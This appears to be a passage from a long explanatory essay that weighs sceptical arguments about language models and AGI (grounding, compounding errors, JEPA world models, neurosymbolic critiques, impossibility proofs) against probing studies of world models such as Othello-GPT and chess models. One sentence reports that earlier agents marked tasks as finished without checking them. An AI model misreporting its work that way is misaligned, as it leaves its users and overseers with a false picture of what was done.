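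Bender and Koller also described a narrower experiment, which researchers can partly carry out. A model trained on English text is given unlabelled photographs and asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous, because nothing connects the words to the photographs. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) examines whether that is so. A language model turns the word "dog" into a list of numbers, and a separate vision model turns a picture of a dog into another list. If both place dogs near wolves and far from lorries, a simple linear map can convert one set of lists into the other. The paper concludes from such maps that "some level of referential semantics" emerges from training on text alone. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same kind of result against Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment. Researchers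 usually need some matched words and pictures to fit the map, but a model that needs so little help must already have learned a good deal about how dogs relate to other things.

Whether this counts as meaning depends on the definition. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts Bender and Koller's conclusion if meaning requires contact with a reality outside language. It adds that, by this definition, a translation system that consults a rich internal model of the world still works without meaning if it built that model from language. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) borrows the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference, the thing it picks out, and its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. It argues that a language model's representations could carry sense even if they lack reference. For predictions about AGI, the quality of the internal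 model matters more than whether we say it has meaning, because an octopus that gave correct instructions for a catapult would show remarkable engineering ability under either definition.

Cheng and Cotterell offer a formal version of the sceptical argument. Let M be what the speaker means, U the utterance, and C the context, including who is speaking and what they said before. The uncertainty about M that remains once you have only U is

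H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even in context, and it is usually small. The second is the ambiguity that only context can clear up. If an utterance leaves two meanings equally likely, no listener can guess correctly more than half the time. The theorem extends this to any representation of the utterance, even one produced by a perfect learner with unlimited text. Cheng and Cotterell tested it on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which leave out a pronoun. Under their formula, a system that sees only the line can name the pronoun no more than about 93 per cent of the time. A crude rule that gives the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I" scored 85 per cent, and the language models did little better.

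This limits what anyone can get from a single line without its surroundings. Models that had also trained on images did not get past the ceiling, and a Chinese speaker reading the same line on a slip of paper wouldn't either. In ordinary use, a language model receives much more context, sometimes hundreds of pages. An earlier result is closer to Bender and Koller's claim about learning. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill and colleagues (2021) showed that in some languages, even a perfect learner with unlimited text could not work out which expressions have the same meaning. The result leaves open whether English is one of these languages, or how far short a learner of English would fall.

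### Errors that compound

LeCun's best-known argument is that language models become more likely to go wrong as their answers get longer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose every token has a probability e of introducing an error from which the answer can't recover. The chance that an answer of n tokens avoids such an error is then (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.01, that chance is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, for an answer of 100 tokens, and about 0.004 per cent for one of 1,000. On this view, long answers are almost bound to fail, and a better model only increases the length at which failure becomes likely.

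Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that errors are independent, that they are equally likely at every step, and that nothing corrects them. The last assumption is the weakest, because a model can reread its work, run its code and try again. If a checking step repairs 99 out of 100 errors, the effective error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without an uncorrected error rises to about 90 per cent. But a model that misunderstood the problem may approve its own mistake. Such errors are not independent, and we can't use the formula to estimate how often they happen.

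In practice, the errors seem serious but repairable. A columnist for Infobae who builds such systems for companies writes that until 2025 a model left to run in a loop for ten steps would lose track of its task. Models reported tasks as finished without checking, lost information from the middle of long jobs and could not recover when a tool failed. These problems have become less common, partly because the surrounding software now tests the work before accepting it, but none has disappeared.

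The formula can also support the optimists. A process with error rate e has a 50 per cent chance of completing about 0.69/e steps without an error, which is 69 steps at 1 per cent and 690 at 0.1 per cent. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten therefore makes it feasible to complete tasks ten times as long, which may help to explain why time horizons have grown so quickly. LeCun has identified a good reason why long tasks are hard for language models. To show that these tasks will stay hard, he would need to show that there is a limit to how far both e and the rate of uncorrected errors can fall.

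### Text as a thin signal

LeCun's other argument concerns training data. Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, explains that LeCun regards language as an already highly compressed record of knowledge. A network has to model how people communicate to predict the next token, whereas to predict video it has to model how objects move and how they persist when hidden. In talks, LeCun often points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the optic nerves carry around 2 megabytes a second, has received about 10^14 bytes through the eyes alone. That is roughly as much data as a large language model gets from all its text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

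But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of this data, yet they reason and plan well. LeCun can reply that they still have touch and hearing, which also provide data that text lacks. Self-driving cars are a harder case for him. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation, while a learner in Florida needs 50 supervised hours. The Waymo system gets plenty of sensory data and still learns far more slowly than a teenager, so switching from text to cameras cannot be enough.

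LeCun also wants to change what the network predicts. A system that generates video has to produce every pixel of the next frame, including details nobody could predict, such as ripples and leaves. In his alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network called the encoder turns an image into a shorter list of numbers. Another network, the predictor, takes the list for the visible part of a scene and predicts the list for a hidden or future part. Training penalises the distance between this prediction and the encoder's list for what was actually there. The predictor doesn't have to predict the ripples if the encoder leaves them out.

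The encoder in such a network could easily make every prediction perfect but useless by giving every scene the same list. Researchers call this collapse, and they prevent it by adding constraints that force the lists for different scenes to spread out. For a robot, they also feed the predictor a possible action. This makes the network a world model in the strong sense, because software can try out many movements on the predicted lists before the robot moves, and choose the one that ends closest to the goal.

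Meta, where LeCun worked until November 2025, built a version called V-JEPA 2 with 1.2 billion parameters. According to *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), it trained on more than a million hours of video and a million images, and then on about 62 hours of robot data. It then completed between 65 and 80 per cent of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, on robot arms in two laboratories where Meta had collected no training data. Because 62 hours is very little experience for a robot, this is evidence that training on video first reduces the amount of robot data needed later. But the tasks were short, the laboratories were controlled, and the robots still failed 20 to 35 per cent of the time, so they remain far less capable than LeCun's 17-year-old driver.

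### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised 1.03 billion dollars in March 2026, when it reportedly had only twelve employees, according to heise online's *World model instead of LLM*. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), he said the goal was systems that "understand the physical world, have persistent memory, can reason" and can plan. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the company is starting with fundamental research and is not the kind to release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* gives a median date of May 2028 for the company's first public release, and a 15 per cent chance that a world model beats the best language models on a real benchmark by 2028.

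So far the evidence consists mostly of research papers by LeCun and people who work with him. LeWorldModel, a network of only about 15 million parameters, learns directly from pixels and plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pretrained models, according to French Tech Journal. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026), by a frequent co-author of LeCun's, describes a design that learns the world model and the choice of actions together. It succeeded at 89.7 per cent of tasks with a lot of contact between objects, compared with 28.6 per cent for earlier JEPAs, and at 46.2 per cent of long tasks, compared with 10.9 per cent. These gains are large, but they are within one family of systems. The results do not compare a JEPA with a language model at anything language models are good at, and the new design still fails at more than half of the long tasks.

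A preprint of 18 November 2026 by Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku is more surprising, because it proves a limit on LeCun's own kind of system. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) explains the problem with a boat that steers one course while an unknown current pushes it off line. The task is to work out where the boat would have ended up on another course in the same current. The preprint shows that a world model trained only on what did happen cannot do this by itself, however much data it has. It proposes using the observed outcome to infer what the current did. In four physics simulators, this raised the share of variation in the answers that the model explained from between 38 and 46 per cent to between 86 and 96 per cent. LeCun and his co-authors added this step rather than abandoning JEPAs, and developers of language models can respond to their critics in the same way.

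### Rules and variables

Marcus has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks need help from symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to variables. A network learns from examples. It does well on new cases that resemble them and badly on cases that don't, and general intelligence has to cope with both. A program that adds numbers column by column does not have this weakness, because the rule works for numbers that nobody has ever written down. Marcus concludes that a general system should combine the two approaches, which researchers call neurosymbolic AI. (Richard Sutton and François Chollet also worry about how these systems deal with novelty, but they propose different remedies.)

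In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), which seemed to show just what Marcus had described. The paper tested models that write a long chain of thought, using four puzzles that the researchers could gradually make harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers over one another, ferrying pairs of people across a river under restrictions, and rearranging stacks of blocks. Because the rules were simple, a program could check every move as well as the final position.

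On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and neither kind could solve the hard ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Giving a model the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes only 11.

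Alex Lawsen, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which began partly as a joke and listed Claude as a co-author. He pointed out that a Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, too many to list within the models' output limit. Some transcripts showed a model stopping because the list was getting too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one. He also noticed that the river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, and that Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve those cases.

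Including unsolvable puzzles was clearly a mistake. The output limit explains the failures on the largest towers, but models also failed with ten disks or fewer, where the full solution takes at most 1,023 moves and would have fitted within the limit. Some of those failures may have been random errors. A model that makes an average of one error in 500 moves would finish the five-disk puzzle 94 per cent of the time but the ten-disk puzzle only 13 per cent of the time, even if it understood the method. Lawsen's program is weak evidence of flexible reasoning, because the standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks.

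Neither reply explains the models' failures on the three-pair river crossing, which is short and solvable. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had seen few examples of it in training. If so, familiarity mattered more than length, as Marcus would predict. However, the paper tested models from early 2025, so its results don't show whether neural networks in general have this weakness or only those models do.

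### Whether harnesses concede the point

By November 2026 Marcus was arguing that the companies had quietly adopted his view. In an interview that Infobae describes, he said that since late 2023 they have surrounded their models with conventional programming while letting the public believe that they only make the models bigger. There is good evidence that they have added conventional programming. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The leak contained more than 500,000 lines of harness and no model, and one study estimated that 98.4 per cent of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to answer in an exact format, but it did so only 93 per cent of the time. It reached 100 per cent only when engineers added a rule that blocked every other output.

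Proof checkers, which accept a mathematical proof only if each step follows from explicit rules, fit Marcus's description even better. A language model, which is a neural network, proposes a proof, and the checker, which is a symbolic program, tests its logic. Training with verifiable rewards uses the same kind of program. If "neurosymbolic" covers any network that works with rule-based software, Marcus is right that the leading companies now build neurosymbolic systems.

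The charge of concealment is much weaker, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles about their harnesses. It is also unclear whether the harness supplies the ability to handle unfamiliar cases, which is what Marcus said networks lacked. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the models have not seen before, the best score with the same minimal harness rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 81.2 per cent in November, so the gain must have come mainly from the models. Adapting the harness to the individual model still raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 63.9 to 99.1 per cent, and that of Claude Fable 5.2 from 79.3 to 97.7. But Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says his team deletes instructions and code with every new model, and that what remains, apart from the visual interface, is nearly all safety rules, permissions and automatic checks.

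Marcus still calls these additions "patches" and wants the field to start over. This is hard to reconcile with his claim to vindication. If adding rules to a language model counts as neurosymbolic AI, then the hybrid he recommended already exists and is improving quickly, which is a reason to expect AGI sooner. If it doesn't count, because the symbols need to be part of how the system represents the world, then the companies have conceded much less than he says.

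### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a far stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computing time grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic machine could finish.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw examples from a distribution D of situations paired with what people do in them. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that responds acceptably to a new situation s a little more often than random guessing would:

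Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s contains those acceptable in situation s, and n is the size of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Ingenia also needs to succeed only some of the time. These requirements are very weak, which is why the result sounds so damaging.

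The proof shows that a method for Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem computer scientists already regard as intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, you receive bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and you have to say which. If Ingenia had a method that worked, you could run it on the strings and check whether the program it found beat chance. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so Ingenia cannot have such a method.

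In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the flaw in the distribution D. D is meant to describe human behaviour, but the proof allows any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. A method could fail on cryptographic output and still learn how people behave, because human behaviour is highly structured. A record of chess moves, for example, has to follow the rules of chess.

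Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also rule out tasks that machines can already learn. Every step applies equally when "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, yet neural networks learned to classify ImageNet in 2012. The same steps would also imply that it is intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

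To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive bias, the built-in tendencies that make a learner good at some patterns and bad at others. One possible repair is to argue that, because people can carry out algorithms, some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as any computation. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms, and notes that if they write down their intermediate steps, those steps may make the learning easier. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, but his objection still seems decisive, because the theorem does not show that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn.

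### Whether complex systems defeat mathematics

On 9 October, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restated another impossibility argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They hold that human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living body in a changing natural and social environment, and that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, so no computer will reproduce what the human system does. They say that we will never obtain the right model, even with faster hardware. They do not appeal to a soul or to anything else outside physics.

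The technical core of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time for one individual equals the average over many individuals at once. They use the physicist Ole Peters's example of a gamble that multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player's wealth is typically multiplied by √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.95, each round, so someone who keeps playing will typically end up with almost nothing. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic in a much deeper way, so that the future keeps producing situations that past data do not represent. Machine learning's guarantees depend on the assumption that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and a good training score does not guarantee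 good performance where that assumption fails.

Landgrebe and Smith reply to two standard objections. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They answer that the theorem behind this claim assumes a fixed function to approximate and does not show that training will find the right network. The second is that the brain is a physical system, and a computer could in principle simulate any physical system. They answer that a simulation would need the starting state of about 10^26 particles, which nobody could measure. Both replies are fair, but they show only that two popular arguments for the possibility of AGI are incomplete, not that AGI is impossible.

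For that, the premise about complex systems would have to show that a machine needs a complete model of a human being to match human abilities. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that partial models can work well. They say that language models capture most of syntax and are very effective at software engineering when people carefully review the output. The mathematics of ergodicity doesn't determine where partial models must stop improving. Chess programs beat every human player without modelling any player's brain. The gamble is also non-ergodic, yet one line of arithmetic describes it exactly, so some non-ergodic processes can be described mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, so the important step needs a separate argument.

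Anyone who accepts the premise must also explain why it doesn't apply to brains. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the human brain's ability to respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. So a finite physical system with a limited past can cope with an open-ended future. Evolution produced that system without an explicit model of it, and engineers don't need one to train a network either. Landgrebe and Smith answer that training can only capture the distribution it samples from. That would mean a trained system isn't guaranteed to work when the world changes, but not that it is certain to fail. How badly it does under such changes has to be measured.

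Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines will fail tests built from continually renewed data held out of training, because they will not cope with token sequences missing from their training material. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 would have seemed to confirm this in March 2026, but by November they seemed closer to refuting it. A defender could reply that developers had by then trained their models on similar games, which may well be true. The impossibility claim would then depend on how similar the training games were to the test games, and ergodic theory provides no way to determine that.

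## The reply that language models learn world models

Bender, LeCun and Marcus all doubt that a system can get far by predicting text. The best-known reply comes from Geoffrey Hinton and his former student Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. They argue that predicting text well enough requires a model of whatever produced the text. Researchers have since tested this, mostly by training networks on small worlds, such as board games, and then looking inside the networks for models of those worlds.

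### Why prediction might require a model

Sutskever gives the example of a language model that has processed a detective novel up to the last page, where the detective names the murderer. If the model has only learned which words tend to follow "the murderer is", it will spread its probability over all the suspects. To predict the name better, it has to keep track of who was in the library and whose alibi was false. Training favours parameter changes that improve prediction, so it should eventually favour keeping track of such facts.

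In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) points out that ordinary text is full of actions and their consequences, so predicting the next token can teach a model several things. To continue "She left the butter in the hot pan and it", a model has to predict the result of an action. To continue "The butter had melted because she", it has to infer the action from the result. To continue "She wanted to melt the butter, so she", it has to find an action that achieves a goal. Zhu concludes only that this training may produce implicit representations of the world.

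"May" is much weaker than "requires". A perfect predictor of every possible text might well need to follow the plot of a detective novel, but real models only have to predict well on average. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on knowing who the murderer is, and following the plot raises the model's probability for that token from 0.1 to 0.9. The penalty on that token falls from 2.30 to 0.11, but the average penalty over all 10,000 tokens falls by only about 0.0002. Training therefore pushes the model only very weakly towards following the plot, and the model can reduce its average penalty much more by learning grammar and common phrases.

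We also can't infer from a model's good predictions how it makes them. A table listing every detective novel with its murderer would predict the murderer as well as a careful reader. No network can store a table of everything people might write, so it has to learn something more compact. That could be a world model or a large collection of rules of thumb.

Finally, the people who write text are often wrong. If most writers think that lightning never strikes the same place twice, a good predictor will reproduce the mistake. Hinton and Sutskever can answer that a good enough model would represent both the lightning and the people who are wrong about it. But the argument doesn't show how good a predictor has to be to do this.

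### How to find a board inside a network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested the idea with Othello, a game played on an eight-by-eight board. On each move, a player must trap a line of one or more of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "C5, C4", without telling it anything about the board or the rules. It had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which already hold discs when the game starts.

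D5 is one of those central squares, and it starts with a white disc. Suppose Black opens by playing C5, the square directly above. This traps the white disc between C5 and a black disc on E5, so D5 turns black. The model has received only the token for C5, which contains no information about D5. White now has three legal moves, C4, C6 and E6.

To find out whether the model represents the colour of D5, the researchers record the 512 numbers that one of its layers computes after processing "C5". They train a probe on many other games to predict from these numbers whether D5 is black, white or empty, then check whether it predicts black here.

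Even if the probe predicts the colours of the discs accurately, it might be calculating them itself. The activations contain traces of the moves so far, and a powerful enough classifier could learn to work out the colours from those traces. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters, which also preserves some information about the moves but has learned nothing about Othello. If the probe does much worse on this network, the trained model must have done a good part of the calculation. Researchers also test the probe on games it was not trained on, so that it cannot succeed by memorising positions.

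The model might also compute the colour of D5 and never use it. So the researchers change the 512 numbers until the probe reads D5 as white, and then let the model finish its computation. With a white disc on D5, C6 would no longer be legal for White, while B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. If the model's predictions change to match, it must be using its representation of the square. No legal game reaches this position, because a black disc on C5 always turns D5 black, so the model cannot have copied the new moves from a game in its training data.

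### What the board games showed

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To test whether it had memorised the games, they trained another copy without games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top prediction was still illegal just 0.02 per cent of the time on sequences absent from its training data.

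The best probe misread 1.7 per cent of squares in the trained model, while the same kind of probe misread at least 25 per cent in the random network. The researchers then intervened on 2,000 positions, half of which no legal game could reach. For each one, they counted the legal moves on the altered board that the model failed to predict and the illegal moves that it predicted. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for reachable positions and from 2.59 to 0.06 for unreachable ones. So the model used its representation of the board, even in positions unlike anything it had trained on.

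The successful probe was a small neural network with two layers. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares. A sceptic could still suspect that the two-layer probe was computing part of the board state itself, rather than reading it from the model's activations.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT mainly represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. A black disc on D5 is "yours" when it is White's turn and "mine" one move later, so a linear probe for "black" has to find a pattern that reverses after every move. When Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell "mine", "yours" and "empty" apart, its accuracy rose from about 75 to 99.6 per cent.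 A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, which can hardly work out which discs have been flipped over 30 moves, so the model must be working that out.

They could also change the owner of a disc by adding a single list of numbers to the activations in each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. This is strong evidence that they had understood how the model stores the board. But they also found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often computes the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes the board. Editing the stored board still changed the model's predictions late in the game, so the model seems to combine the board with quicker methods that work when few squares are empty.

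Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' representations to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99 per cent accuracy. This makes it harder to argue that the probe learned the board from its labels. The seven models also learned very similar features of the board, which suggests that the result does not depend on the design of one network.

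However, Othello with random moves is an unusually easy world to learn. The rules have no exceptions, and 20 million random games cover every kind of position. When Li and colleagues trained their model on about 112,000 games between human players, it predicted an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time, and the best probe misclassified 9.4 per cent of squares. Perhaps language models represent the board reliably only when someone generates ideal training data.

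### A model of the players as well as the board

Researchers had tested language models on human chess games before Othello-GPT. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) uses a notation that records the square a piece leaves and then the square it reaches. If you give a model the moves of a game followed by "f1", its next token shows whether it has kept track of what stands on f1. This tests the model's behaviour but does not reveal how it represents the board.

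Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the Othello model trained on human games had been trained on too few. He trained a model with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in 16 million chess games people had played online. It made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and won 64 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a strong chess program. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying old games.

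A linear probe identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with 74.7 per cent in a network with random parameters. Karvonen then chose a piece that the model was about to move and deleted it from the model's activations, without changing the list of moves. Before the deletion, only 40.5 per cent of the model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, and most of the illegal ones were attempts to move it. After the deletion, 92 per cent were legal. The intervention also blurred the model's representation of other pieces, which may explain some of the remaining errors. A large amount of human data therefore seems to be enough for a model to learn to represent the board, at least in a game with fixed rules.

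The model had also learned to estimate how good the players were. The transcripts contained no ratings, but a probe of the model could tell games by weak players from games by strong ones 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for a probe of the random network. This is close to what Sutskever's argument predicts, because estimating the strength of the two people who produced a transcript helps to predict their next move.

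Karvonen also made the model play better by adding a list of numbers that represented high skill. When games began with 20 random moves, this raised its win rate against Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. A likely explanation is that random moves look like weak play, so the model had been predicting weak moves. It could play better than it usually did, but its training rewarded accurate prediction, whether or not the move was good. A system can therefore have a model of the world, or of the people in it, without being trained to use that model well, and the companies use reinforcement learning partly to provide that training.

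### Models trained on ordinary text

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark studied Llama 2 models, which had trained on ordinary text rather than only on chess. They gave the models the names of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They did the same with dates, using historical figures, works of art and news headlines, and found that the models represented both locations and dates.

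This is less surprising than the Othello board, because people often mention neighbouring towns together when they write. In 2012 Louwerse and Benesh used the statistics of words in *The Lord of the Rings* to recover much of the geography of Middle-earth. Their result counts against Bender and Koller's octopus argument, since the text contained a usable map of a place that nobody has visited. It also means that a probe that finds a map in a model may be reading associations between names. Finding a map does not show that the model could use it to plan a journey.

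Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses what it represents. The researchers replaced part of the model with a more readable approximation, made of millions of components that often respond to recognisable concepts. They could then trace which components activated which others while the model completed a sentence.

One prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The researchers found that components for Dallas activated components for Texas, which combined with components for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas components with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributed to the original answer, so the model used both this two-step route and a simple association between words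 that often occur together.

They also gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended with "rabbit". Components for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". This answers the common objection that a system trained to predict one token at a time cannot plan ahead. The best next word in a poem depends on how the line will end, so training on single tokens can reward planning. Still, the plan covered fewer than a dozen words and concerned only the model's own text. The researchers said that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples therefore show that the model can combine facts and plan ahead, but not how often it does so.

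### Predicting what happens next

A representation of a board, or of Texas, is a world model only in the weak sense. A simulator also has to predict what an action will change. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this in five text-based environments, including a house where an agent looks for and uses objects, a set of science experiments, a text adventure and an online shop. A model received the history so far and an action, such as opening a drawer, and had to predict exactly what the environment would return.

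General-purpose models did fairly well without any special training. Given three worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 77 per cent of the responses in the house and 73 per cent in the science experiments. GPT-5 scored 35 per cent in the house with no examples and 67 per cent with three. The test accepted only exact matches, so the examples may have helped partly by showing GPT-5 the right wording. Training on recorded interactions helped much more. An open model with only 7 billion parameters, trained this way, reached 99.9 per cent in the house and 98.6 per cent in the experiments, though only 79 per cent in the shop.

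A simulator also has to stay accurate over many steps, and LeCun's argument about compounding errors suggests that it will not. In the text adventure, the trained model's predictions matched the real environment exactly 70.6 per cent of the time. If every mismatch made a run fail, only about 3 per cent of ten-step runs would succeed. Li, Wang and colleagues checked this by letting AI agents act in the simulated adventure and then repeating the same actions in the real one. The repeated actions succeeded 92 per cent as often as actions the agents chose in the real environment. Most of the mismatches must therefore have been harmless, partly because the same situation can be described in different words. This ratio was 96 per cent in the house and 91 per cent in the experiments, but only 67 per cent in the shop, where a search can return a huge variety of products.

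These results show that a language model can act as a simulator in the strong sense, at least in worlds that follow fixed rules. They are weaker evidence that ordinary pretraining produces such a simulator, because the near-perfect scores came from models trained on tens of thousands of interactions with the same environments. In the house and experiment environments, the researchers also gave the simulator a full description of the starting state, including things the agent could not see.

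### Representing a world without using it

A general system would also have to work out how an unfamiliar world is arranged. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) studied this with grids of fruit. A grid might have four rows and four columns, for example, with a different fruit in each cell. The model never sees the grid, only a list of fruits from a random walk, in which each fruit is next to the previous one in the grid. It then has to name the fruit two cells to the right of, say, the lime. A few solved pairs show which direction counts as right.

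Earlier in 2026, Lepori and colleagues had found that language models failed at this task even when their activations reflected the arrangement of the grid. Matsutani and colleagues added examples from other grids, each with its own random walk, questions and answers. The fruits were in different places, so the model could not copy an answer. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families.

A probe could identify which fruits were neighbours about equally well with or without the extra examples, but the examples moved the models' map to directions in the activations almost at right angles to the old ones. Erasing the map also did more damage, relative to erasing unrelated information, when the models had seen the extra examples. The models represented the grid in both cases, but relied on it more once the examples showed how to use it.

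This result helps both sides. Language models can build a map of a world they have never encountered from a list of words alone, and they can learn to use it without changing their parameters. But a researcher who had stopped after the probe would have credited them with an ability they did not yet have. The detailed experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may need less help.

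### A theorem about capable agents

All these experiments test whether a particular system has a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent good enough at a wide range of tasks must have learned one. Their theorem is the closest thing to a rigorous version of "requires", but it applies to achieving goals, whereas Hinton and Sutskever's argument is about predicting text.

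The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states. In each state s, the agent chooses an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities never change, the agent can always see the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. There are at least two actions. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent has to satisfy

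P(success of this agent) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent).

If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent. The agent is also deterministic, which means that it always makes the same choice in the same situation. Anyone who can give it goals and watch what it does can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

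|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 35 per cent of attempts. Before making 20 attempts, it must press one of two buttons. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens no more than k times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. When k is 6, blue is the better choice, with a 58 per cent chance of success. When k is 7, red is better, with a 60 per cent chance. A robot that always makes the best choice will therefore switch from blue to red at 7, and 7 divided by 20 is 0.35, so an observer can learn how often the door opens by watching which button the robot presses. The robot could not choose well for every k without information about the door.

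The estimate improves as the agent masters longer goals. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of depth 50 and 0.024 for goals of depth 1,000. For a rare event with a P of 0.01, the error at depth 50 could be as large as about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so a competent agent may have learned almost nothing about how likely such events are. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimises only the immediate result of its next action need not learn these probabilities at all.

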